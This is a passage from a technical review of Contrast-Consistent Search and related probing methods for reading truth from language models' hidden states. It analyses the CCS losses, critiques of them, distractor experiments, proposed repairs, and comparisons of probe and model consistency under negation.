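A useless probe can minimize either loss alone. One that always outputs 0.5 has zero consistency loss, and one that always outputs 0 has zero confidence loss. To make both losses small, a probe has to give one text in each pair a value near 1 and the other a value near 0.

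This table applies the losses to the invented probabilities from the first section, with each claim as x⁺ and its negation as x⁻.

| Claim | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper conducts electricity | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.1156 | 0.0016 | 0.1172 |
| Vienna lies on the Danube | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.1936 | 0.3969 | 0.5905 |
| Spiders are insects | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.0036 | 0.2116 | 0.2152 |
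| Mercury is larger than Mars | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.0004 | 0.0225 | 0.0229 |

The Mercury pair has by far the lowest loss, although both of its verdicts are wrong. Exchanging the two probabilities in any row reverses the verdict and leaves the loss unchanged, so CCS doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true". Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on each test set, so a CCS score can't fall below 50%. They suggest that conjunctions could identify the "true" side without labels.

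The training also builds in the probe's confidence. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that if a probe outputs 0.6 and 0.4 for a pair, changing the outputs to 0.99 and 0.01 always lowers the loss, however uncertain the language model is. The loss falls from 0.16 to 0.0001. They conclude that CCS can at best recover yes-or-no beliefs, not degrees of belief.

### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six models of the time on ten datasets covering sentiment, topics, inference, story completion and question answering. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because its training had included nine of the ten datasets. Across the other five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers averaged 62.8%, or 67.2% after Burns and colleagues moved the threshold so that each answer came up half the time. Logistic regression trained with labels averaged 83.7%.

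The accuracy of CCS also varied less with the prompt. Burns and colleagues used between 8 and 13 prompts for each dataset. The standard deviation of accuracy across prompts was 3.2 percentage points for CCS, 6.9 for the models' answers and 6.1 for the answers with the adjusted threshold.

Part of this stability also comes from the set-up, because each probe was trained on all the prompts for its dataset, with separate normalisation for each prompt. Similar accuracy across prompts also doesn't guarantee the same answers, since a readout can score 80% with each of two prompts but get different questions wrong.

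In a third experiment, Burns and colleagues tried to mislead models by putting a series of wrongly answered questions before the prompt. Most models were barely affected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. A footnote reports that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have caused UnifiedQA's drop. This weakens the evidence that CCS still finds the truth when a model is misled into wrong answers. The result also depended on which hidden states CCS used. Its accuracy held up on UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the input, but fell from 81.0% to 73.5% on the decoder, which produces the output.

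The losses contain no information about which answers are right, so the accuracies show that the hidden states of these models held information about the answers and that CCS often found it.

### Why a small negation gap is not evidence here

The consistency loss is the squared negation gap, so a small gap on pairs like those in the training set shows only that the optimisation succeeded.

The averaged prediction in step 5 makes this worse. If the averaged prediction for "yes" is ½[p(x⁺) + 1 − p(x⁻)], then swapping the two texts gives the averaged prediction for "no", ½[p(x⁻) + 1 − p(x⁺)]. The two sum to exactly 1 for every possible probe, including one with random weights.

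A small gap on new questions shows that the model represents some feature that takes opposite values in the two texts of a pair, but this feature need not be truth.

Levinstein and Herrmann's test of CCS illustrates this. They used LLaMA 30b again, with statements about scientific facts and companies as x⁺ and their negations as x⁻. These are the results for a small neural-network probe:

| Layer | CCS loss | Average output, affirmative | Average output, negated | Accuracy |
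|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.013 | 0.389 | 0.601 | 50.2% |
| 56 | 0.003 | 0.990 | 0.012 | 56.8% |
| 60 | 0.009 | 0.968 | 0.035 | 55.2% |

At layers 56 and 60, the probe had learned to label affirmative statements true and negated ones false, despite the normalisation. At layer 52, it had learned some other feature, which led it to label the affirmative statement true in roughly 39% of pairs, regardless of the facts.

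The losses limit how often these probes contradicted themselves. When a probe gives both statements in a pair the same verdict, the loss for that pair is at least 0.125, with the minimum at outputs of 0.5 and 0.25. A mean loss of 0.013 therefore allows contradictions in at most about 11% of pairs, and the limits for the other two layers are lower. The probes are very consistent by the negation test, but their accuracy is close to guessing.

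### Any yes-or-no feature can reach zero loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this weakness is general. Take any feature h that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, for instance whether the question has an even number of letters. Let the probe output p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Then

consistency loss: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0,

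confidence loss: min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, since one of h and 1 − h is always 0.

The averaged prediction is ½[h + 1 − (1 − h)] = h, so this probe answers "yes" exactly when the number of letters is even. A sigmoid's output never reaches 0 or 1, but it can get arbitrarily close.

Farquhar and colleagues' second theorem covers probes that don't reach zero loss. For any CCS probe and any chosen set of verdicts, some other probe gives those verdicts with the same loss. They prove this for a corrected confidence loss, because the original one favours low outputs. For a probe that must give the same output k to every text, the total loss with the original confidence term is (2k − 1)² + k², which is smallest at k = 0.4 rather than 0.5.

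Levinstein and Herrmann had already raised a philosophical version of the objection. They argue that we can't use coherence to distinguish "true" from properties such as "true and commonly believed" or "believed by most people". For any property P, the probability that a statement is true and has P and the probability that it is false or lacks P add up to 1.

That identity is correct, but it compares a property with its complement, whereas CCS applies the same probe to a statement and its negation. This difference matters for the two examples. If a claim is true but hardly anyone believes it, "true and commonly believed" holds for neither the claim nor its negation, so a probe for this property would output 0 for both and have a consistency loss of 1. "Believed by most people" is harder to exclude. If most people believe a false claim, the property holds for that claim and not for its negation,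 so the probe passes the test but is wrong about both. The objection therefore works for common belief wherever most people have an opinion.

Adding more laws of logic to the training would not entirely remove this problem. Farquhar and colleagues expect powerful models to represent other people's beliefs, because doing so helps predict what those people write. The beliefs of a person who reasons well obey the same laws of logic as the truth does.

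### Random words and other people's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a theorem about possible probes doesn't show which probe CCS will find in practice. They therefore planted other features in the prompts and looked at what the probes learned. For each experiment, they trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights.

In the first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave DeepMind's Chinchilla-70B film reviews, each followed by a claim that the sentiment was positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS had classified the reviews well without these words, but with them its accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. Many of the probes instead predicted the added word with 100% accuracy.

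The next distractor was more realistic. Farquhar and colleagues introduced an expert called Alice in the prompt and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of each review. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, was more resistant, and the effect became clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

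In a third experiment, the prompt never stated Alice's opinion of the final text. Its worked examples showed that she dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong answer when a text is about a company, but classifies other topics correctly. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla-70B gave the wrong answer that Alice would give, although the probes did well on other topics.

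The strength of these effects depends on the model. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues repeated the tests on smaller open models in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024). On Mistral-7B, Alice's stated opinion reduced CCS's accuracy on sentiment to 56%, but only a few of the probes had learned her opinion. The researchers couldn't reproduce the company result on any of the three models they tried.

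*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that planting a punctuation pattern or a grammatical tense in a set of maths problems changed the accuracy of most of these methods by only a few percentage points. Political leaning was a much stronger distractor, though nobody had planted it. On LIAR, a set of claims labelled for factual correctness, the prompts were about whether each claim was correct, yet nearly all the methods gave verdicts that matched the claim's political stance better than its correctness.

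### Can a linear probe fit every feature?

A defender of CCS could reply that the theorem allows arbitrary probes, but CCS normally uses a linear one. A linear probe can't compute whether a question has an even number of letters unless the model represents this property along some direction.

On the training pairs alone, this restriction may not help much. Burns and colleagues trained on about 600 questions per dataset, which gives 1,200 hidden states for a single prompt. If each state has 4,096 entries, the probe has more adjustable weights than conditions to meet, so it can generally fit almost any pattern of opposite verdicts. With nine prompts, and so 10,800 states, it no longer can. A probe that had memorised an arbitrary pattern would also fail on new questions, so the reply is right that few features could carry over to them.

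It also explains part of Levinstein and Herrmann's result. After normalisation, a linear probe's average score before the sigmoid is b on both sets, so the probe can hardly give almost all affirmative statements a high value and almost all negated ones a low value. The neural network in their table did not have this limit. But they also tried other kinds of probe, and accuracy never rose above 57%.

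Still, the linear probes that Farquhar and colleagues trained detected "Banana", which seems impossible at first. Both texts in a pair end in the same word, so a direction for "ends in Banana" would give them the same score, and the consistency loss would be high.

Laurito and colleagues offer an explanation. They suggest that a model also represents combinations of features along directions of their own. One such combination is the exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two features is present:

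| End of the text | Contains "positive" | Contains "Banana" | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| negative. Banana | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| positive. Shed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| negative. Shed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The XOR feature takes opposite values within each pair, so it satisfies both losses. It averages 0.5 over each of the "positive" and "negative" sets of texts, so normalising the sets separately doesn't remove it. The averaged prediction along this direction is 1 for every "Shed" pair and 0 for every "Banana" pair.

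Truth is also a combination of two features, since whether "Are cats mammals? No" is true depends on whether the answer given matches the right answer. The result with Alice might reflect such a combination too. Farquhar and colleagues note that their probes may only have checked whether the final "positive" or "negative" matched the word in her stated opinion. A linear probe can therefore find only features that the model represents, but truth is just one of several such features.

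### Three attempts at repair

Laurito and colleagues changed the normalisation. They average the two hidden states in each pair, group the pairs by these averages, and normalise the "yes" and "no" states separately within each group. If the groups match the random words, every text in one group ends in "Banana", so the XOR feature there depends only on whether the text contains "positive" or "negative", and normalisation removes it.

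On Mistral-7B with random words, the new normalisation raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77%, while logistic regression with labels reached 94%. With Alice's opinion, CCS accuracy rose from 56% to 77%. The new normalisation did not make CCS less sensitive to the wording of the instructions. On claims that play on common misconceptions, CCS originally scored 66% with a plain prompt and 76% when the prompt presented the answers as those of a careful Professor Smith. With the new normalisation, it scored 65% and 76%.

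The repair also assumes that the average of a pair carries no information about which text is true. Laurito and colleagues say that this seems to hold in practice, but it could fail for pairs made of a statement and its negation. In the formula from the previous section, the truth-related parts of the two hidden states are tG + tP and −tG + tP, where t is the truth value of the affirmative statement, so their average is tP. At a layer where P is strong, the groups could separate pairs with a true affirmative statement from pairs with a false one. Normalising within each group would then remove the truth signal along with the distraction.

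Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, looked at the losses themselves. They trained probes on Llama-2-7B with both losses, then with only one:

| Dataset | Both losses | Confidence loss only | Consistency loss only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| Film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

The consistency loss, which gave CCS its rationale, contributes little to accuracy. Burns and colleagues also tested a method that uses neither of CCS's losses. It takes the direction along which the differences between paired hidden states vary most, and its average accuracy was 70.1%, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Most of the accuracy seems to come from the contrast pairs and the normalisation.

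Schouten and Bloem explain the role of the confidence loss as follows. If the hidden states hardly vary along some direction, a probe pointing that way outputs about 0.5 for everything and is consistent for no interesting reason. The confidence loss pushes the probe towards directions with more variation. They replace both losses with one criterion, which looks for opposite scores relative to the variation along a direction. For a vector θ of length 1 and centred states x⁺ and x⁻,

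[θ·(x⁺ + x⁻)]² − (θ·x⁺)² − (θ·x⁻)² = 2(θ·x⁺)(θ·x⁻).

The right side is strongly negative when the two scores are large and have opposite signs. Finding the θ that minimizes its sum over all pairs is an eigenvalue problem, a standard calculation that needs no random starting weights. Solving it gives a list of directions, ranked by how consistently they separate the pairs.

The first direction on this list did about as well as CCS where CCS was reliable. The list was more useful where CCS failed, as on COPA, a dataset about plausible causes and effects. There, the first direction separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones, while the second predicted the right answers with 70% accuracy. Schouten and Bloem could recognise this only by looking at examples and comparing the directions with labels, so the method can show that there are several candidate directions but not which one tracks the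 right answers.

In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) kept the CCS training unchanged and added a consistency test. They paired harmful statements with safe statements that contradict them, and added "Yes" and "No" to each. The CCS losses train the probe to be consistent between "Yes" and "No" after the same statement, but not between the two statements.

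One of their measures compares the output for the safe statement with "Yes" to the output for the harmful one with "No", then the safe one with "No" to the harmful one with "Yes", and averages the squared differences. Let a and c be the outputs for the safe and the harmful statement, each with "Yes". If the probe is perfectly consistent, so that its "Yes" and "No" outputs for each statement sum to 1, the measure reduces to (a + c − 1)², the squared negation gap between the two statements. Training did not target this gap, so it can count as evidence.

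As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this changed the measure by 0.274 on average, while switching between direct negations and freely worded opposites changed it by only 0.030. The probes were therefore responding to what "not" means, not just to an extra word.

The scores don't show strong consistency, though. A second measure, the contradiction index, rises when a probe accepts both statements or rejects both. Its median was 0.41 in the large-model layers that separated harmful from safe statements with at least 75% accuracy, compared with 0.5 for a probe that always outputs 0.5. The statements also include stereotypes and moral claims, so the results are weak evidence about consistency on plain facts.

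### Consistency that comes from the labels

A supervised probe is trained without a consistency loss, but its labels are consistent. If the training set labels "Vienna lies on the Danube" true, it labels the negation false. A probe that learns to predict both labels accurately will therefore rarely contradict itself.

Let e₁ be the probe's error rate on statements, e₂ its error rate on their negations, and w the share of pairs in which both verdicts are wrong. The probe contradicts itself when exactly one verdict is wrong, so the share of contradictory pairs is r = e₁ + e₂ − 2w. Since w lies between 0 and the smaller of the two error rates, r has the same limits as in the earlier estimate for Levinstein and Herrmann's supervised probes:

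|e₁ − e₂| ≤ r ≤ e₁ + e₂.

A probe with 97% accuracy on both statements and negations can contradict itself on at most 6% of pairs, because each contradiction requires an error on either the statement or its negation. Reporting its accuracy and its low contradiction rate as separate findings counts much of the same evidence twice.

What accuracy leaves open is how the errors fall. These two invented probes both have 97% accuracy on 1,000 statements and their negations:

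| | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on statements | 30 | 30 |
| Errors on negations | 30 | 30 |
| Pairs with both verdicts wrong | 1 | 24 |
| Pairs with one verdict wrong | 58 | 12 |

Probe A's errors on the two sentences in a pair are almost unrelated, as if it occasionally got each one wrong by chance. When Probe B gets one sentence wrong, it usually gets the other wrong too. It might label "Spiders are insects" true and "Spiders are not insects" false, as a person with a settled but mistaken belief would. The labels can't explain this, because they trained the probe to give the opposite answer on both sentences.

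Some claims are harder than others, and this alone makes errors cluster in the same pairs. If a probe guesses independently on a statement and its negation, it gets both wrong a quarter of the time and exactly one wrong half the time, so a third of the pairs with any error have two. We would expect no larger share from independent errors, provided the probe does no worse than guessing on any claim. Probe B's share is 24 out of 36, or two thirds, so its errors need another explanation.

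When a probe errs on both a claim and its negation, the model may hold a false belief, but there are other possible explanations. If a claim is mislabeled, so is its negation, and a correct probe appears to err on both. Levinstein and Herrmann found a doubtful case in the dataset they used, which labels as true the statement that humans have five senses. A probe that tracks common belief would also err on both wherever most people are mistaken. Anyone who finds such errors should therefore check the labels first, and then whether the errors follow popular misconceptions.

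### Relations that training left out

A consistency test avoids this circularity when it checks a relation that the probe was not trained to satisfy, through either its loss or its labels. The simplest example is the test in the previous section, where probes are trained only on affirmative statements and then tested on negations. Probes fail this test often enough that passing it is informative.

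Bao and colleagues took probes trained on simple statements and tested them on sentences joined by "and" or "or". On Llama-3.1-8B, all the probes transferred to both kinds, though on three of the topics they did clearly better with "and". The training included no compound sentences, so this result can't come from training on them.

Their test compares a probe's verdicts with the facts, but a probe can score well even if some of its verdicts contradict each other. A stricter test would compare the probe's verdict on a compound sentence with its verdicts on the parts. A consistent probe labels "A and B" true exactly when it labels both A and B true, and labels "A or B" true exactly when it labels at least one of them true.

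The probe's errors are again the most informative cases. Suppose a probe trained without compound sentences wrongly accepts "Spiders are insects" and correctly accepts "Copper conducts electricity". If it is consistent, it should also accept "Spiders are insects and copper conducts electricity", although that sentence is false. Accepting it would lower the probe's accuracy but would be good evidence of consistency, because neither the facts nor the training would have led the probe to do so.

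## Under negation, is the probe more consistent than the model's own answer?

A model's raw answers can contradict each other far more often than a probe's outputs do, but much of that difference can come from a badly placed threshold. The clearest evidence is from Villuri and colleagues, whose smallest model contradicts itself on every pair of a statement and its negation, while the probe can do so on at most about a fifth. Moving the model's threshold removes much of this inconsistency, and for larger models the published figures don't show whether the probe or the model's own answers are more consistent.

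### How consistent are the answers?

Li and colleagues built their 480 pairs from 160 items with three possible labels each. Some items covered how one sentence relates to another, and the rest covered what the passages of a medical paper imply about its research question. They scored Qwen3.8-27B in two ways and compared it with Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text.

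| Readout | Mean negation gap | Pairs with a gap above 0.1 | Accepts both | Rejects both | Same-verdict share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, first word | 0.293 | 66.5% | 4 | 196 | 41.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated probability | 0.122 | 11.9% | 47 | 10 | 11.9% |
| Jev | 0.064 | 19.0% | 31 | 1 | 6.7% |

A probe with a same-verdict share of 25% would therefore look more consistent than Qwen3.8-27B's first-word answers and less consistent than its stated probabilities.

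The ranking also depends on the measure. Large gaps are rarer in Qwen3.8-27B's stated probabilities than in Jev's, yet the stated probabilities contradict each other almost twice as often. This is because they take few distinct values, and 70% of them were either 0.05 or 0.95. If a statement gets one of these values and its negation gets the other, the two sum to exactly 1, but if both get 0.95, the gap is 0.9.

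The first-word readout leans heavily towards "no". Its mean signed gap was −0.264, compared with a mean absolute gap of 0.293, so about 95% of the total gap came from pairs that summed to less than 1. A lower threshold for "yes" might therefore repair many of these contradictions, but probably not all of them, because the mean gap was 0.477 for the label "entailment" and only about 0.11 for "contradiction" and "negative". Li and colleagues conclude that the violations are more than a constant shift.

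The word "not" explains only part of the inconsistency. Li and colleagues also asked whether the label was "either X or Y", which means the same as "not Z" when there are three labels. The mean gap between a label and this version of its complement was 0.343, larger than with "not".

Imel and Qi found something similar in smaller models. The models played participants in a simulated discussion. Each prompt contained a claim, the participant's current probability for it and the probabilities other participants reported. To test consistency, Imel and Qi replaced the claim with its complement and every probability p in the prompt with 1 − p. The answers to the original and altered prompts should sum to 1.

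On 2,304 such prompts from a running simulation, Qwen3-4B's answers summed to 1.18 on average. On 48 real claims from fact-checkers, the mean absolute gap was 0.326. Showing the model an official source reversed the lean on the simulation prompts, changing the mean signed gap from +0.18 to −0.11, so no single threshold could correct for both.

They also invented 24 small worlds with exactly two possible outcomes, such as a token that is either red or blue. When the prompt contained evidence that settled the question, 215 of Qwen3-4B's 288 pairs summed to exactly 1. The mean gap from 1 was still 0.17, so the other 73 pairs must have missed by about 0.67 on average. When "the token is not red" replaced "the token is blue", the gap grew for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B and shrank for Gemma-3-4B.

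These prompts include other people's opinions, so they don't measure only how a model judges a plain statement. Two other studies come closer. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) compared the scores that six base models (models without instruction training) gave to suitable and unsuitable answer words. Accuracy was 89% to 97% on affirmative prompts and 53% to 64% on negated ones. If each negated prompt has an affirmative counterpart, the difference between the two accuracies implies that at least 25% of pairs are contradictory for Qwen3 and at least 43% for Mistral, with the other models in between.

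*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* includes a direct count of how often models contradict themselves under negation, though only as part of a control. The models judged whether one text followed from another or whether a response was safe, and then answered the negated question about the same text. The control kept only pairs in which both answers expressed the same judgment, which left 44% to 74% of the pairs, depending on the model. Almost all the dropped pairs were disagreements, so the models contradicted themselves on roughly a quarter to a half of the pairs.

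The models in these studies are small or medium-sized. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for complementary claims summed to almost exactly 1, so the strongest models may answer much more consistently.

### A model that answers YES to everything

Villuri and colleagues scored the probes and the model's answers on the same inputs. They wrote out 30 patterns of logical proof in 20 topics each, producing 600 sets of premises, each with a valid conclusion. The model had to answer YES or NO when asked whether a candidate conclusion followed from the premises.

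For each valid conclusion, Villuri and colleagues also had a language model write an invalid one that differs by a single edit. The edit flips the polarity in 527 of the 600 cases and swaps names or parts of the sentence in the rest. To guard against quirks of that model, they used fixed rules to generate another 503 invalid conclusions, 329 of which negate the main clause of a valid one.

The probe was a logistic regression on the hidden state of one layer. It was trained on 29 of the 30 proof patterns and tested on the one left out, for each pattern in turn, so it couldn't succeed by memorising which patterns go with which verdicts.

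Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 valid and edited conclusions and to all 503 rule-made ones. Villuri and colleagues don't score pairs, but their results imply a same-verdict share of 100% on the 329 negation pairs, because the model accepted both the negation and the original conclusion in each pair.

Accepting both a conclusion and its negation is a contradiction, because consistent premises can't imply both. Rejecting both can be correct, because neither follows if the premises leave the question open. Opposite answers are the right standard here only because every original conclusion follows from its premises.

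Reversing the order of the two answer options changed nothing. When the researchers negated the question, which switched every correct answer, accuracy fell to 38%. The model still mostly answered YES, and 32 of its 40 NO answers were for invalid conclusions, where YES was now correct. The answers evidently reflected some information about validity, but a strong tendency to agree outweighed it.

### Three ways to fail

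An accuracy of 50% can have several causes, and Villuri and colleagues distinguish three by comparing the AUROC of the logit margin with that of a probe:

- Miscalibration: the margin ranks valid conclusions above invalid ones, but nearly all margins lie on one side of zero. A new threshold repairs the answers.
- Misalignment: the probe separates valid from invalid conclusions, but the margin doesn't. The information exists in the hidden states and only a readout with access to them can recover it.
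- Absence: neither the margin nor the probe does much better than guessing, so there is nothing for either to recover.

Another test of the diagnosis used a different task, in which an ant moves around a grid and the model judges a claim about where it ends up. On routes of four to six moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, both close to chance, so there was little signal in either. On routes of two or three moves, the figures were 0.59 and 0.70. The probe had a clearer advantage on these shorter routes, but neither readout was good.

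Qwen3-0.6B's failure on the proofs is mostly miscalibration, as the first column shows:

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free text | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced choice | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Share of margins above zero | 100% | 46.5% | 53.1% |
| Accuracy of the margin with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
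| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe minus margin | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The probe's lead shrinks from 0.076 to about 0.01 as the models grow. At 4B and 8B the margin is centred near zero and needs no correction. The 8B model's free-text score is low because some of its replies contain no YES or NO. A consistency test would have to exclude these replies or count them as a separate kind of failure.

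Some large gaps between probe and answer are harder to explain by the threshold. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, asked eight models about cause and effect in imagined settings that contradict common sense, such as a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. On 80 such questions, linear probes were at least 96.9% accurate in recovering the answer the prompt supported, while the models' yes-or-no answers were right 35% to 53% of the time.

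Since 47.5% of the right answers were "yes", a model that always gave the same answer would score 47.5% or 52.5%. Adding an offset to a perfect ranking couldn't push accuracy below 47.5%, so with a score of 35%, ranking by the margin must put some questions in the wrong order. This looks more like misalignment, with the answers following common sense instead of the prompt.

Ding and Zhang pair the question "Does A cause B?" with "Does B cause A?" A model can answer "no" to both without contradicting itself, so these pairs don't test consistency under negation.

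### Repairing the answers with one number

Villuri and colleagues express the offset in standard deviations of the margin. For Qwen3-0.6B, the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so even the lowest margins were positive.

Suppose a model gives these margins to three true claims and their negations (the numbers are invented):

| Claim | Margins for claim and negation | Answers | Margins minus 4 | New answers |
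|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna lies on the Danube | 5.0 and 3.0 | yes, yes | 1.0 and −1.0 | yes, no |
| Copper conducts electricity | 6.5 and 4.5 | yes, yes | 2.5 and 0.5 | yes, yes |
| Mercury is smaller than Mars | 3.5 and 1.5 | yes, yes | −0.5 and −2.5 | no, no |

At first the model contradicts itself on all three claims. The median of the six margins is 4. Subtracting the median from the two Vienna margins leaves 1 and −1, which correspond to probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. This reduces the negation gap for Vienna from about 0.95 to zero.

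The other two pairs still contradict themselves. Each claim scores 2 higher than its negation, but some pairs score higher overall than others, so no single threshold falls between the two margins of every pair. The AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89, because the true statement scores higher than the false one in eight of the nine possible comparisons. Qwen3-0.6B's margin has about the same AUROC, so many contradictions can remain even when the ranking is good and the threshold is well placed.

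Answering "yes" to whichever statement in each pair has the higher margin would get all three pairs right, but it would also guarantee opposite verdicts whatever the margins were. Imel and Qi tried a repair that averages the two reports in the same way as CCS, and they point out that it also makes any pair consistent.

Subtracting the median is fairer. It makes half of the answers "yes", which is necessary for consistency but not sufficient. If the margins were random numbers, about half of the pairs would still be contradictory. The subtraction also needs no labels when the set pairs every claim with its negation, because exactly half of those statements are true.

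On the real data, Villuri and colleagues fitted the threshold on 29 proof patterns and tested it on the remaining one. The best threshold for Qwen3-0.6B was about 2.93. Subtracting the median gave the same accuracy, 81%.

Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. The offset fell from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01 and accuracy rose to 82%. The margin's AUROC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893, so the examples seem to have mainly moved the threshold. When the model instead wrote out its reasoning before answering, its accuracy reached 90%, higher than with any threshold and about the same as the probe's.

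The right correction depends on the prompt. Villuri and colleagues varied the phrasing, the answer words and the order of the options across five models. In the 90 set-ups where the answer words had a meaning of their own, accuracy fell as the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93). A threshold fitted on one phrasing gave 77% to 83% accuracy on phrasings with a similar offset, but only 63% to 75% when the offsets differed by two standard deviations.

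Changing the threshold cannot fix a margin that ranks invalid conclusions above valid ones. When Qwen3-4B had to answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, the margin's AUROC fell to 0.03 with one order of the options. Subtracting the median there should give mostly opposite verdicts within pairs, but nearly all of them would be wrong. A threshold fitted for accuracy would raise accuracy but lower consistency. Its accuracy could reach only about 50%, roughly what a model gets by giving every conclusion the same answer and so contradicting itself on every pair.

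### How many pairs could be contradictory?

Accuracy limits the number of contradictory pairs, as the previous section explained, and the share of YES answers limits it too. If a model answered YES once and NO once in every pair, exactly half of its answers would be YES. Any departure from a half must come from pairs with two equal answers. If y is the share of YES answers and e the overall error rate, the share r of contradictory pairs satisfies

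|2y − 1| ≤ r ≤ 2e.

This table applies the formula to Villuri and colleagues' 600 pairs, each made up of a valid conclusion and an edited version of it. The edit flips the polarity in all but 73 pairs, so not all of them are negation pairs. A lower limit of zero means only that the published figures don't rule out zero.

| Readout | Accuracy | Lowest possible share of contradictory pairs | Highest possible share |
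|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, forced choice | 50.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6B, fitted threshold | 81.0% | 0% | 38% |
| 0.6B, probe | 89.8% | 0% | 20% |
| 4B, forced choice | 92.3% | 7% | 15% |
| 4B, fitted threshold | 92.7% | 0% | 15% |
| 4B, probe | 95.0% | 0% | 10% |
| 8B, forced choice | 94.3% | 6% | 11% |

For the 0.6B model, the probe is certainly more consistent than the uncorrected answers. Correcting the answers with a fitted threshold makes the two ranges of possible contradiction rates overlap, so either readout could be more consistent. For the 4B model, the ranges overlap even without the correction, because the answers contradict each other on 7% to 15% of pairs and the probe on at most 10%.

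The probe is probably slightly more consistent than the model's own answer, simply because it makes fewer errors. But an advantage that comes from accuracy wouldn't show that the probe detects a steadier judgment than the answer reflects.

### Can the probe do without the premises?

A probe might also separate conclusions from their negations without detecting whether the conclusions follow from the premises. To test this, Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the model's input and trained probes on the hidden states for the candidate conclusion alone. These probes reached an AUROC of 0.933 on the rule-made negations, compared with 0.994 when the input included the premises.

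Without premises, a conclusion has nothing to follow from, so the probe must have used something in the sentences themselves. The researchers suggest it used plausibility. A conclusion such as "the application builds successfully" may sound more natural than its negation. The probe could also be responding to the negating word, if most of the valid conclusions are affirmative.

This matters more for consistency than for accuracy because a readout that only detects the word "not" passes the negation test, as the first section showed. A probe can therefore most easily be consistent through this shortcut on the pairs with the cleanest logical contrast.

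Other kinds of edit make this less likely. For some of the invalid conclusions, the researchers swapped the roles of two things in the sentence but kept the same words. The probe's AUROC on these was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them. So the probe does use the premises, but its near-perfect score on negations is weak evidence of that.

Plausibility could help the margin too, so the confound doesn't necessarily favour the probe. A better test would include as many valid conclusions with "not" as without it, so that neither the word nor the oddness of negated sentences would predict whether a conclusion is valid.

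### Negating the question instead of the statement

Researchers can also leave the statement as it is and negate the question about it. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* separates this from negating the statement. It warns that a question such as "Is it not correct that...?" can encourage a model to agree with whoever is asking, so its main question templates use "Is it false that...?" instead. For the same reason, Li and colleagues asked "Is it true that the label is not X?" rather than "Is the label not X?"

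A consistent probe has to reverse its verdict when the statement is negated. If only the question is negated, the probe's verdict should stay the same because the statement hasn't changed, but the model's answer has to switch from "yes" to "no".

*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* compares a probe with the model's own verdict when the question is negated. Four models judged their own answers to maths, science and general-knowledge questions, first with "Is the proposed answer correct?" and then with "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" The probe was a difference of class means, trained with labels on the first question and read from the last layer just before the model's verdict.

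On the plain question, the probe was slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.815 against 0.788 for the logit margin. The negated question reversed this:

| Task, with negated question | Answer's margin | Probe trained on the plain question | Probe trained on the negated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, four models | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.805 |
| Correctness, Gemma-2-9B | 0.753 | 0.545 | 0.788 |
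| Entailment, four models | 0.627 | 0.504 | 0.827 |
| Safety, four models | 0.782 | 0.480 | 0.881 |

The probe trained on the plain question did worse than the model's own answer in all four rows, and in two of them it was no better than guessing. The result depends partly on the type of probe. On correctness with the four models, a tuned logistic regression scored 0.732, better than the models' own answers, but on Gemma-2-9B it scored 0.610, worse than the model's own answer.

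The choice of layer matters even more. Halfway through the layers of the four models, negating the question barely changed the probe's AUROC on correctness, which was 0.786 with the plain question and 0.783 with the negated one. Negation hurt the probe in later layers, presumably because the hidden state there also holds information about which word to output. When the question is negated, "yes" goes with an incorrect answer instead of a correct one, which misleads a probe that has partly learned to detect an upcoming "yes".

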